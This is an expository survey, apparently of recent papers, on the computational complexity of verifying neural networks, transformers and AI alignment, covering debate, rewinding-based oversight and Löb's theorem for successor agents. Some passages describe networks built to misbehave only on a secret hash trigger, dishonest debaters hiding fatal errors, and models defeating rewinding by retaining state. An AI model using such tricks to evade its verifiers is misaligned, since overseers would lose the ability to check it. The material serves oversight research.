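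In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show that verification is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector specifications if the input contains every weight written out at its final width. If the input instead contains exact weights and a separate width written in binary, verification is still NP-complete for linear specifications, by their argument, but PSPACE-complete for bit-vector specifications with fixed-point numbers. The exact complexity of the bit-vector case is open for general floating-point numbers, because adding two numbers of very different sizes can require shifting one of them by an exponentially large number of places. They attribute the rise from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, but their results indicate that it requires both that language and the binary width, since bit-vector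 specifications alone leave the problem in NP.

The hardness proof adds up all the clause values at once, so for n clauses it requires numbers with about log₂ n bits before the binary point. But verification is NP-hard even for networks on hardware that uses only a handful of bits per number, as long as the networks can keep growing. A network can instead combine clause values two at a time with ReLU(a + b − 1), which equals 1 only if a and b are both 1, so no sum exceeds 3.

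### Networks in a loop

Controllers and AI agents run the same network repeatedly. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that a ReLU network with only four neurons per layer can simulate any Turing machine when its four outputs become its next inputs.

The digits of a base-4 number encode the tape, with 1 standing for the symbol 0 and 3 for the symbol 1, so the tape 1011 becomes 0.3133. A number whose first digit is 1 lies between 1/4 and 1/2, and one whose first digit is 3 lies between 3/4 and 1. The gap lets a ReLU network, which can only compute continuous functions, tell the two symbols apart. To move the head, the network multiplies the number by 4 and removes the leading digit. One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, another stores the rest of the tape and the machine's state, and a third is scratch space.

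The fourth number handles invalid starting points, which cause a difficulty like the one with fractions in the 3SAT proof. A verification question usually allows every starting point in some box, but most of those points contain the digit 0 or 2 and so encode no tape. The fourth number rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit, and it never falls again. The specification counts only runs in which this number stays at zero.

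Deciding whether the loop can reach a target region within T steps is NP-complete if T is written in unary, where a million takes a million marks. It is NEXP-complete if T is written in binary, where a million takes twenty digits. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable.

All three results rely on exact arithmetic, since each tape cell takes up two bits and a 64-bit number has room for only 32 cells. With 8-bit numbers, the four neurons have 2^32 possible joint values. A computer can use half a gigabyte of memory to record which ones the neurons have reached, so verification is easy however long the loop runs.

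A looped network with n neurons and b bits per number is a program with nb true-or-false variables. ReLUs can compute "and", "or" and "not", so a looped network can carry out one step of any such program. Reachability for wider looped networks on fixed-width hardware is therefore PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is unlimited, as it is for such programs. This is the result that applies to an agent on a real machine.

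Bournez and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of verification grows with depth or the number of steps, not with width. This holds for their narrow networks, but Sälzer and Lange show that verification is also hard for networks that have a single hidden layer and grow only in width. The hardness also extends beyond ReLU. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that tolerates small errors is NP-complete for networks with six neurons per layer and tanh, GELU or other common smooth activations. They leave attention, the main component of language models, as an open problem.

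### Transformers

Language models are *transformers*, networks in which each position in a text gathers information from other positions through *attention*. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analyse a simplified kind with *unique hard attention*, where each position reads only from the position with the highest score. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this problem. The result holds even if every number has a fixed number of bits.

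The proof relies on transformers' ability to count. In one example, a small transformer accepts only texts of the form 0000a#0001b#0010c# and so on up to 1111, where each pair of neighbouring letters must be on a list of allowed pairs. With n-digit labels, the text has 2^n labelled blocks, but the transformer grows only polynomially with n. The blocks can serve as the tape cells of a Turing machine, and a longer text can record the whole tape at each successive step. The transformer in the proof accepts only correct records of accepting runs. A machine with 2^n cells can run for about 2^(2^n) steps, so for n = 10 the shortest accepted text may have more than 10^300 symbols.

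No deployed model reads a text that long. With a fixed context window, the question "does some prompt make the model output this token?" is in NP, because such a prompt is itself a short certificate. If the model goes on to generate a long text by always picking its most likely token, the window acts as its memory, and the question is again the PSPACE question about programs. Bergsträßer and colleagues therefore establish a limit on verifying a transformer for inputs of every length, but certifying a model with a fixed window doesn't require verifying it for every length.

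Other mathematical models of transformers allow unlimited precision or unlimited text. Some of these can simulate every Turing machine, so the halting problem makes their verification undecidable.

| System | Precision | Input length or steps | Specification | Complexity | Does it cover fixed-width machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | Exact fractions | One pass | Linear inequalities | NP-complete | No |
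| Quantised network, weights written out in full | Fixed number of bits | One pass | Linear or bit-vector | NP-complete | Yes |
| Network with a separate bit-width, in binary | Fixed-point or floating-point | One pass | Linear | NP-complete | Yes |
| Network with a separate bit-width, in binary | Fixed-point | One pass | Bit-vector | PSPACE-complete | No, the proof needs numbers of 2^k bits |
| Network with a separate bit-width, in binary | General floating-point | One pass | Bit-vector | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP | No, the proof needs numbers of 2^k bits |
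| Looped network, four neurons wide | Exact fractions | At most T steps, T in unary | Linear | NP-complete | No |
| Looped network, four neurons wide | Exact fractions | At most T steps, T in binary | Linear | NEXP-complete | No |
| Looped network, four neurons wide | Exact fractions | No limit on steps | Linear | Undecidable | No |
| Looped network of any width | Fixed number of bits | No limit on steps | Linear | PSPACE-complete | Yes |
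| Transformer with unique hard attention | Exact or fixed number of bits | Texts of any length | Accepts some text | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes for the numbers, no for a fixed context window |
| Transformer with a fixed context window | Fixed number of bits | One pass | Outputs a given token | In NP | Yes |
| Transformer that can simulate every Turing machine | Unlimited precision or text | No limit | Any non-trivial property of its behaviour | Undecidable | No |

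### Agarwal's theorem

Some authors draw general conclusions about alignment from theorems like these. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), later retitled *No Certificate for Alignment*, proves that no verification procedure can be sound, general (its verdict covers every possible input) and tractable (it runs in polynomial time) at once. Any two of the three are achievable. For instance, exhaustive search on a finite domain is sound and general but slow, and a verifier that covers only a small region of inputs can be sound and fast.

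In addition to these three properties, the theorem must require completeness, meaning that the verifier certifies every system that is in fact aligned. A verifier that certifies nothing has all three properties, because it is sound and fast and never issues a certificate that fails to cover every input. An incomplete verifier can also have all three and still be useful. For example, it could certify exactly those systems that pass every output through a proven filter, and return no verdict on the rest. For feedforward networks, Agarwal's result is NP-hardness, so ruling out a polynomial-time procedure also requires assuming that P and NP differ.

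Agarwal also shows that finitely many observations generally cannot certify such a property over an unlimited set of inputs. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) shows a similar obstacle for a finite set of inputs. It analyses how many labelled examples are needed to certify that a trained system computes exactly the intended function. For circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum is large enough, a single gate more than the function needs can make that number exponential. The spare gate can recognise one particular input and flip the answer there, so an examiner who skips any input cannot rule out a circuit that fails on it. With 64-bit inputs, that means about 10^19 examples. This obstacle doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the circuit, because it can check the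 spare gate directly.

### Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma

Gumbau Mezquita's trilemma states that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For finite systems, it rests on clause 1 of his Theorem 6, which uses *partial fixed-point logic*. This logic extends first-order logic with an operator that repeatedly recomputes a relation until it stops changing, much as a program overwrites its memory. On finite structures whose elements have a fixed order, it expresses exactly the properties in PSPACE. Clause 1 states that checking one fixed structure is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. It also states that for some specifications no sub-exponential procedure exists if P and PSPACE differ.

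The theorem linking this logic to PSPACE fixes the specification and lets the structure grow. If both are fixed, only one yes-or-no question remains. One of two trivial programs, "print yes" or "print no", answers it correctly, although we may not know which. A single question therefore has no asymptotic complexity and cannot meaningfully be called PSPACE-hard.

Clause 1 holds if the structure is fixed and the specifications can grow. Evaluating first-order sentences is PSPACE-complete even over a structure with just two elements, true and false. The clause then concerns a verifier that must handle arbitrarily long specifications for the same machine, which a developer with one machine and one specification doesn't need.

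If P differs from PSPACE, no PSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but some are known to have sub-exponential ones, so the claim about sub-exponential procedures is wrong on any reading. For example, suppose brute force evaluates a logical formula of n symbols in about 2^n steps, and we pad each formula with blanks until it has N = n² symbols. The padded problem is still PSPACE-complete, but brute force now takes only about 2^√N steps. For N = 10,000, that is 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. Ruling out such running times requires stronger assumptions, such as the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables.

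If P and PSPACE differ, no verifier for the whole infinite family of problems can be sound, complete and fast. A verifier can still be all three on individual problems in the family, as SPIN's full search of the six-floor lift was.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites many of the same theorems more cautiously. He grants that they are worst-case results and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, and he concludes only that they limit the prospect of a general procedure. His list still combines theorems that measure length in very different ways. Model checking for linear temporal logic, a language for properties such as "every request is eventually served", is PSPACE-complete because of the length of the specification. For a fixed specification, the time is proportional to the size of the state graph. The EXPSPACE result for transformers,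 by contrast, depends on texts of unlimited length.

### Chess and checkers

Gumbau Mezquita illustrates his argument with chess. Because the game has finitely many positions, about 10^44 by his estimate, a computer can in principle determine the best move in each. He adds that chess on an N×N board is PSPACE-complete, and that finding an efficient algorithm for it would be equivalent to showing that P equals PSPACE.

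Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the usual version of N×N chess is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. A version that must end after a polynomial number of moves is in PSPACE, because searching it needs only polynomial memory. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the usual version, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

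Neither result concerns the ordinary 8×8 board. Solving ordinary chess by enumeration is infeasible because there are about 10^44 positions. A machine that examined 10^18 positions a second would need about 3 × 10^18 years.

Robson proved in 1984 that N×N checkers is EXPTIME-complete too. Yet Schaeffer and colleagues solved the ordinary 8×8 game in 2007, proving that it ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the proof took about 10^14 calculations over 18 years, or one for every five million positions. The proof could ignore most positions because showing that a player can avoid losing needs only one good reply to each move by the opponent. Stored results for positions with few pieces also let the search stop long before the end of each game.

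The two N×N games are thus in the same complexity class, but people have solved only one of the 8×8 games. Nobody could have predicted this from the class. The number of positions, and how many of them a proof could skip, were much more informative.

### Hard instances and trained networks

Worst-case theorems imply that, unless P equals NP, every fast verifier will fail on some networks, and people can build such networks on purpose. For example, a network could compute SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits, and misbehave only if the result equals one particular string. A verifier would have to either find an allowed input that produces that string or prove that none exists, and nobody knows a feasible way to do either for a string chosen at random. Because this is a single network of fixed size, its difficulty is not asymptotic.

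Großmann describes a related result by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Constructions like these matter most when the verifier doesn't trust whoever made the network.

The theorems rely on networks built to encode 3SAT puzzles or cryptographic functions, so they don't establish how hard ordinarily trained networks are to verify. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their results and suggest that width and depth are worse guides than the number of *unstable* neurons, meaning ReLUs that are active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others. A stable ReLU is linear on the allowed inputs, so if only 20 of a network's 1,000 ReLUs are unstable, a verifier needs to solve at most 2^20 linear programs, or about a million, instead of 2^1,000.

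The number of unstable neurons depends on the specification as well as the network. If the allowed inputs are tiny variations on one image, most ReLUs may stay stable, but more become unstable as the input region grows. Henzinger and colleagues tested their tool on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It settled every case at the smallest size of variation they tried, but 56% at four times that size. A guarantee for every possible prompt covers about the largest possible region, so few neurons would probably stay stable.

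Training could also rule out some of the hard cases. The loop that simulates a Turing machine multiplies a number by 4 whenever the head moves, which magnifies small differences between inputs. Some training methods keep a network from magnifying differences. Bournez and colleagues believe that verifying such a network in a loop, with a limit on the number of steps, is no longer NEXP-hard, but they have not proved it.

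## How long a proof must be, and what interaction can save

The theorems above mostly measure the work of finding an answer. Once someone has found it, others need only check a proof, which can take far less work than finding one. Every true property of a finite system can be proved by enumeration, so the question is whether a shorter proof exists.

### Short proofs for every tautology

A *tautology* is a formula that is true for all values of its true-or-false variables, such as "x or not x". One can rewrite many claims about finite systems as tautologies. For example, to claim that a program avoids bad states for a hundred steps, one gives each step its own copy of the program's variables and writes "if the first copy is a starting state and each copy follows from the one before, then no copy is a bad state".

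A *proof system* for tautologies is any format in which a computer can check proofs in polynomial time and exactly the tautologies have proofs. Reckhow (1975) showed that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies exists if and only if NP equals coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates for tautologies. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP would then be in NP, and the two classes would be equal. Conversely, if the classes are equal, every tautology has a short certificate by the definition of NP, and these certificates form a proof system.

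Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, every proof system, including those not yet invented, has tautologies whose shortest proofs outgrow every polynomial. This result concerns infinite families of tautologies, so it doesn't show that any particular claim lacks a short proof. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The relative efficiency of propositional proof systems*, noted that the best known upper bound on proof length was exponential in every system. If NP = coNP but P still differs from NP, every tautology has a short proof, but no fast method can find them all.

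### Pigeons and holes

Proof length also depends heavily on the proof system. *Resolution* has a single rule, which lets one conclude "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". To prove a claim, one writes its negation as a list of clauses and applies the rule until a contradiction appears. Most modern SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment making a formula true, are based on resolution.

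By the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proofs of this principle grow exponentially with n. A person can prove it in one line, because n + 1 pigeons in different holes would occupy n + 1 holes. Resolution clauses can refer only to particular pigeons in particular holes, so they cannot express a count compactly.

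*Extended resolution* also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations, which is enough for a short proof. Stephen Cook published one in 1976. Each round removes the last pigeon, moves any other pigeon in the last hole to the hole just freed, and then removes the last hole. This leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, still without sharing. Eventually two pigeons must occupy a single hole without sharing it, which is a contradiction. The new variables describe which pigeon is in which hole after each round. Each round takes about n³ steps, so the whole proof takes about n⁴, or roughly a hundred million steps for a hundred holes. Enumeration would have to check 2^10,100 assignments.

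No comparable lower bound is known for extended resolution. Craig interpolants give another way to prove such bounds for plain resolution, because a short resolution proof always yields a small interpolant. A solver that runs for years on a true claim may therefore just be using the wrong proof system.

### A 200-terabyte proof

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether one can colour the positive whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured this way but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. The first result has a short certificate, a colouring that a computer can check in a second. The second is a claim about all 2^7,825 (about 10^2,355) colourings.

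They gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue, and each triple two clauses, one to rule out all red and one to rule out all blue. A number that occurs in only one triple can always be coloured last, so they dropped that triple, repeating this until no such number was left. Swapping the colours turns any solution into another, so they also fixed the colour of 2,520, the number in the most triples. About 3,700 variables remained.

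One program then split the problem into a million cases, each fixing the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers, and split those into billions of smaller ones. A SAT solver refuted them all. The splitting took 21,900 processor hours and the solving 13,200, or about two days on an 800-core cluster. Heule and colleagues had estimated 300,000 hours with the splitting program's default settings, and cut the total to about 35,000 by tuning its numerical constants by hand.

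The solver logged every clause it derived. A separate program checks each clause by assuming it is false and following the forced consequences to a contradiction. The log format, DRAT, also allows steps that introduce abbreviations, which makes it as powerful as extended resolution, up to a polynomial factor. The complete log was almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues checked all of it, along with a proof that the million cases cover every colouring. They published a 68-gigabyte file describing the cases, which anyone can use to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours and check it in another 16,000. The program that wrote the original formula is 19 lines of C, so a person can check it by reading.

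Two hundred terabytes is about 10^15 bits, so each bit of the proof ruled out more than 10^2,340 colourings on average, a huge saving over enumeration for a problem with fewer than 8,000 variables. The proof still gives a person little idea of why the theorem is true. The last step is easy to follow. In every valid colouring up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Both pairs form a triple with 7,825, so neither colour is left for it. But it takes terabytes to prove that every valid colouring must colour those four numbers this way.

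Heule and colleagues conjecture that a similar limit exists for any number of colours k. They think it conceivable that each k has only giant proofs like theirs, and that these grow so fast with k that standard mathematics cannot prove the conjecture for all k. In that case, every question about a single system would have a proof, but the question about systems of all sizes would not.

### The sum-check protocol

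An *interactive proof* can convince someone without a written proof of this length. A *verifier* with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful but untrusted *prover*, and makes random choices that the prover cannot predict. The *sum-check protocol* is the basic example.

Suppose a circuit outputs 1 exactly when "(x or y) and z" holds, and the prover claims that this happens on 3 of the 8 possible inputs. Both sides first turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A and B" becomes AB, and "A or B" becomes A + B − AB:

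p(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

Unlike the formula, the polynomial is also defined for inputs other than 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

1. The prover adds up p over all four choices of y and z, leaving x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: 1 + 2 = 3. Then it picks a random number, say 5, and puts it in for x, which gives 6.
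2. The prover now has to show that p(5, y, z) adds up to 6. It sends the sum over z, which is 5 − 4y. The verifier checks that 5 + 1 = 6, picks 10 at random for y, and gets −35, which is 66 modulo 101.
3. The prover sends p(5, 10, z), which is 66z. The verifier checks that 0 + 66 = 66, picks 2 for z, and gets 132, which is 31.
4. The verifier computes p(5, 10, 2) itself. The result is −70, which is also 31, so it accepts.

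Now suppose the prover claims 4 inputs instead of 3. It cannot send x + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would not add up to 4, so it has to send some other polynomial, for example 2x + 1. With the same random numbers, the conversation might go like this:

| Round | Correct polynomial | False polynomial | Random number | Correct value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + 1 | 2x + 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
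| 2 | 5 − 4y | 5 + y | 10 | 66 | 15 |
| 3 | 66z | 15z | 2 | 31 | 30 |

The prover passes the check in every round, but each false value forces it to send another false polynomial. At the end, the verifier computes 31 but the prover needs 30, so the verifier rejects. The prover avoids rejection only if the false polynomial and the correct one agree at the random number chosen in some round. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one point, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round and 3/101 overall.

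*ZK Proofs*, a set of lecture slides by Katz, gives the general bound. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so with n variables the chance of accepting a false claim is at most nd divided by the size of the field, which is the number of values the verifier can choose from. Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables, each in at most ten clauses, so that d is at most 10, and the claim is that no input satisfies it. The field's size, a prime, has to exceed 2^1,000, the number of inputs, because otherwise a count equal to the prime would count as zero. The chance of accepting a false claim is then at most 10,000/2^1,000, which is below 10^−297. The verifier does a thousand rounds of arithmetic on numbers with about 300 digits and evaluates the formula's polynomial once.

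### IP = PSPACE, and its conditions

Sum-check verifies a claimed count of the inputs that satisfy a formula. Around 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to formulas that mix "for every" and "there is", using products as well as sums and extra rounds that keep the polynomial degrees low. Evaluating such formulas is PSPACE-complete, so every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier. Because no problem outside PSPACE has one, the theorem is written IP = PSPACE.

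Reachability is one of these problems. Savitch's midpoints turn it into such a formula: "there is" a midpoint such that "for every" half of the path, the same condition holds. A verifier could therefore check a claim that no bad state is reachable, with almost no risk of error, even if it could never explore all 2^n states of a program with n true-or-false variables.

Interaction spares the verifier the enumeration, but the prover still has to carry it out or find a shortcut. In the first round of sum-check, the prover adds up 2^(n−1) terms, which no prover can do by brute force for 1,000 variables. The verifier has to choose random numbers that the prover cannot predict, and the claim has to be fully formal because the verifier itself evaluates the polynomial at the end. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE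 is false for computations that consult a black box, such as a human judge. That matters for a specification like "the contract contains no unfair clause", which nobody can write as a polynomial.

### Debate

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, even with a black box, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *doubly-efficient debate* so that the honest debater would need to do little more work than the task itself requires. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a computation, including what a human would answer wherever the computation consults one. The other, Bob, points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time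 proportional to T log T, the judge answers a constant number of questions, and the honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

If human answers vary from person to person, Alice states probabilities instead, and the judge samples human opinions to test whichever probability Bob disputes. The number of samples grows with K², where K measures how strongly small shifts in human opinion can change the final result. The savings are large when K is a small constant and disappear as K approaches the square root of T.

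*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a circuit with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of the debate. Alice lists the value of every gate, and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads the gate's name, its value and the values of its two inputs, which is about 43 bits for a circuit with a trillion gates.

Doubly-efficient debate works only if Alice can write the computation out. If she has a formal proof that a system is safe, she can write out a run of the proof checker, and the judge doesn't have to read it all. But if the only proof is an enumeration of 2^1,000 states, the computation takes at least 2^1,000 steps, so Alice can't write it out and debate doesn't help.

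A debate can avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into parts and arguing about only one part at a time. But in experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and splits this into a thousand claims that it has no factor in a range, one for each range of possible factors. Bob can quickly test the number and find that it is not prime. But to say which of the thousand claims is false, he would have to find a factor, and no known method does that in reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size.

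*Prover-estimator debate* changes Bob's task. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), he only assigns a probability to each part, and Alice has to pick one that is too high or too low. If neither of them can find the error, Bob wins. However, Alice can win with a true claim only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't overturn it. The main theorem in the first version was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors corrected it, and the July 2026 revision defines stability using the probability of each part on its own.

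*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies this and extends the guarantee from most questions to every question. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random paper from her two thirds exposes her with probability at least 1/4. If she says that 50 of the 99 support it, Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses. When the argument continues for d levels, Bob's chance of ending at a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ measures sensitivity and is 4 in the first example. Five levels then take about a thousand repetitions, while the whole tree has 99^5 parts, or almost ten billion. The paper also proves that no protocol that treats human judgement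 as a black box can do substantially better.

An ordinary mathematical proof is as sensitive to error as an argument can be, because one false step invalidates it. If a claim rests on q steps that must all hold, ρ equals q, and the method takes no less work than checking every step. Stability helps with evidence that accumulates, such as a body of literature or a test suite. The older protocol suits formal proofs better, because Bob can find any false step by running the proof checker.

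### Doing without the second debater

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. They need only one prover if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the black box's answers are wrong. A false output then requires many false answers, so the verifier can spot-check them.

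*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this takes by letting the verifier save an AI model's state and restore it. The verifier asks one question, rewinds the model, and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The honest prover's time grows only in proportion to the size of the computation, and the verifier queries the black box about 1/ε times. In a test whose black box was a classifier of handwritten digits, the verifier made a median of 76 queries, even for a circuit containing 2^26 (67 million) queries. At that size, the method was eight times as fast as direct evaluation after a one-time preparation, but it was slower for circuits with fewer than about seven million queries. The guarantee fails if the model can store information that rewinding doesn't erase. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and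 colleagues consider an advantage because cryptography rests on unproven assumptions. They mention AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would refute one such assumption, the exponential time hypothesis.

A single bad input makes the claim "no input produces a bad output" false, so the claim is not robust. Spot checks can support the weaker claim that at most a fraction ε of inputs are bad, but as with random testing, the one bad input that an attacker is looking for may still exist.

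### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Suppose an AI agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent could approve the successor in advance if it could prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 how Löb's theorem, from 1955, blocks this proof.

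The theorem applies to any T that includes basic arithmetic. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The proof uses a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". If T proves L, then T also proves "if T proves L, then P" and "T proves L", so it proves P. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves P". Combined with the assumption "if T proves P, then P", this gives "if T proves L, then P", which is equivalent to L. T therefore proves L, and so it proves P.

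For the agent, P is "this action is safe". The agent can prove that a successor's proof of P would be trustworthy only if it can prove P without the successor. It cannot prove that T is trustworthy about every statement, because that would include "0 = 1", and T would then prove a contradiction.

Despite this obstacle, the agent can still check a proof that the successor has actually produced. It can also approve successors that use a weaker system, just as set theory can prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but each generation then reasons in a weaker system than the last. Developers can avoid the obstacle by proving an invariant about the machine's behaviour, for example one enforced by a filter that the successor cannot modify, which requires no claim about T.

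### A successor with a limited search

A real successor can only find proofs up to some length n. For any particular P, the agent can then prove "if P has a proof of at most n symbols, then P". Either such a proof exists, in which case T proves P, or the agent can list all texts of up to n symbols and show that none of them is a proof of P. Limiting proof length therefore avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but the number of texts to list grows exponentially with n.

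Pavel Pudlák showed that many natural systems T can prove the statement "T has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols" in a length polynomial in n, which is far shorter than listing every candidate proof. He also found a lower bound on this length, which Urquhart (2018) gives as n/(log n)² in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*. If we ignore constant factors, an agent that can write proofs in T of up to a billion symbols cannot prove the statement for n above about a trillion. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, says it is rather unclear what is known about such explicit numbers for the systems mathematicians actually use.

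The length of the proof depends on the system used, as it does for the pigeonhole principle. Urquhart was replying to a discussion of whether arithmetic proves that it has no contradiction shorter than 2^1,000 symbols. By Pudlák's bound, a proof within arithmetic would need something like 10^295 symbols. Set theory proves in a few pages that arithmetic has no contradiction of any length. An agent therefore needs only a short proof to trust a successor that uses a weaker system, but to trust one that uses an equally strong system, it needs a longer proof the longer the successor searches. Pudlák conjectured that if the successor's system is sufficiently stronger, no polynomial in the length of the search bounds the length of the proof.

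The agent also wants more than freedom from contradiction, because a consistent system can prove false claims. Freedom from contradiction is enough for claims that have short refutations when they are false, because a short proof of such a false claim, combined with its refutation, would be a short contradiction.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited proof searches. Let P(k) be a claim about an agent with search limit k. Suppose T proves that, for all large k, P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, where f grows fast enough. Then T proves that P(k) is true for all large k. A single proof that covers every search limit therefore faces the same obstacle as before, even though each search is finite. The agent can still trust a successor with one fixed limit, using a proof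 whose length is subject to Pudlák's bounds.

Critch uses the theorem to get agents to cooperate. Two programs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each scores higher by defecting, although both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Each program can read the other's code, and it cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the other will cooperate. The two programs cooperate for all large k, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. T can prove that if a short enough proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate, and by the bounded theorem T then proves that they cooperate for all large k. Critch's scheme doesn't depend on how the other program is written, whereas earlier schemes cooperated only with an exact copy and so failed if the code differed trivially.

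The theorem guarantees that a proof exists within the limit, but the programs also have to find it. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 texts of length 100, so trying them in order is hopeless. A practical version would need a better search, or one agent could give the other the proof.

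## Why interpolation fails over finite structures

One way to keep a proof short is to split a system into parts and verify each part separately. This requires finding a statement about the boundary between the parts that the first part guarantees and that is enough to verify the second. In first-order logic, such a statement always exists if the overall claim holds in all structures, finite and infinite, but it may not exist if the claim holds only in finite structures.

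### Craig's theorem

In 1957 William Craig proved that whenever a first-order sentence A implies a first-order sentence B, they have an *interpolant*, which is a sentence that follows from A, implies B, and contains only symbols that occur in both. *Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (ten Cate and Comer, 2025) gives an example in which "there is a cat, and every cat is big and green" implies "some big thing is a cat or a dog". One interpolant is "there is a big cat", which contains neither "green" nor "dog".

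Another of their examples shows how verifiers use interpolants. A program takes a whole number x divisible by 3, adds 1, then adds 2, and returns the result. To prove one step at a time that the result is divisible by 3, a verifier needs a condition that holds between the two additions. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be the values of x before, between and after the additions. Then A is "x₀ is divisible by 3 and x₁ = x₀ + 1", and B is "if x₂ = x₁ + 2, then x₂ is divisible by 3". Apart from the symbols of arithmetic, A and B share only x₁. The interpolant, "x₁ is 1 modulo 3", is the condition the verifier needs.

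An interpolant of this kind summarises one component in the vocabulary it shares with the next. Engineers can replace the first component with any other that guarantees the interpolant, without checking the second again. If the first component is a neural network and the second is a controller that reads its outputs, the interpolant refers only to those outputs, not to the network's internal values.

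The theorem also implies that if no structure satisfies two specifications together, some sentence in their shared vocabulary follows from one and its negation follows from the other. Two teams with incompatible specifications can therefore always state their disagreement in terms they both use. But that statement may be very long. Harvey Friedman proved in 1976 that no computable function of the lengths of A and B bounds the length of the shortest interpolant.

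### Pairs and a triple

Yuri Gurevich showed in 1984 that Craig's theorem fails over finite structures. In ten Cate and Comer's version, sentence A contains one relation symbol, R, and requires R to divide the domain into classes of exactly two elements. Sentence B contains a different relation symbol, S, and requires S to divide the domain into classes of exactly two elements, except for one class of three.

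A finite structure that satisfies A has an even number of elements, and one that satisfies B has an odd number. Over finite structures, A therefore implies "not B". The two sentences share no relation symbols, so an interpolant can use only equality. It must be true in every domain of even size, because pairing off the elements satisfies A. It must be false in every domain of odd size from 3 upwards, because B has a model of every such size. The interpolant would therefore have to express "the number of elements is even" using only equality.

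This doesn't contradict Craig's theorem, because an infinite domain can satisfy A and B together. For example, we can divide the natural numbers into the pairs {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on, and also into {0, 1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on. A therefore doesn't imply "not B" over all structures, so the theorem doesn't apply.

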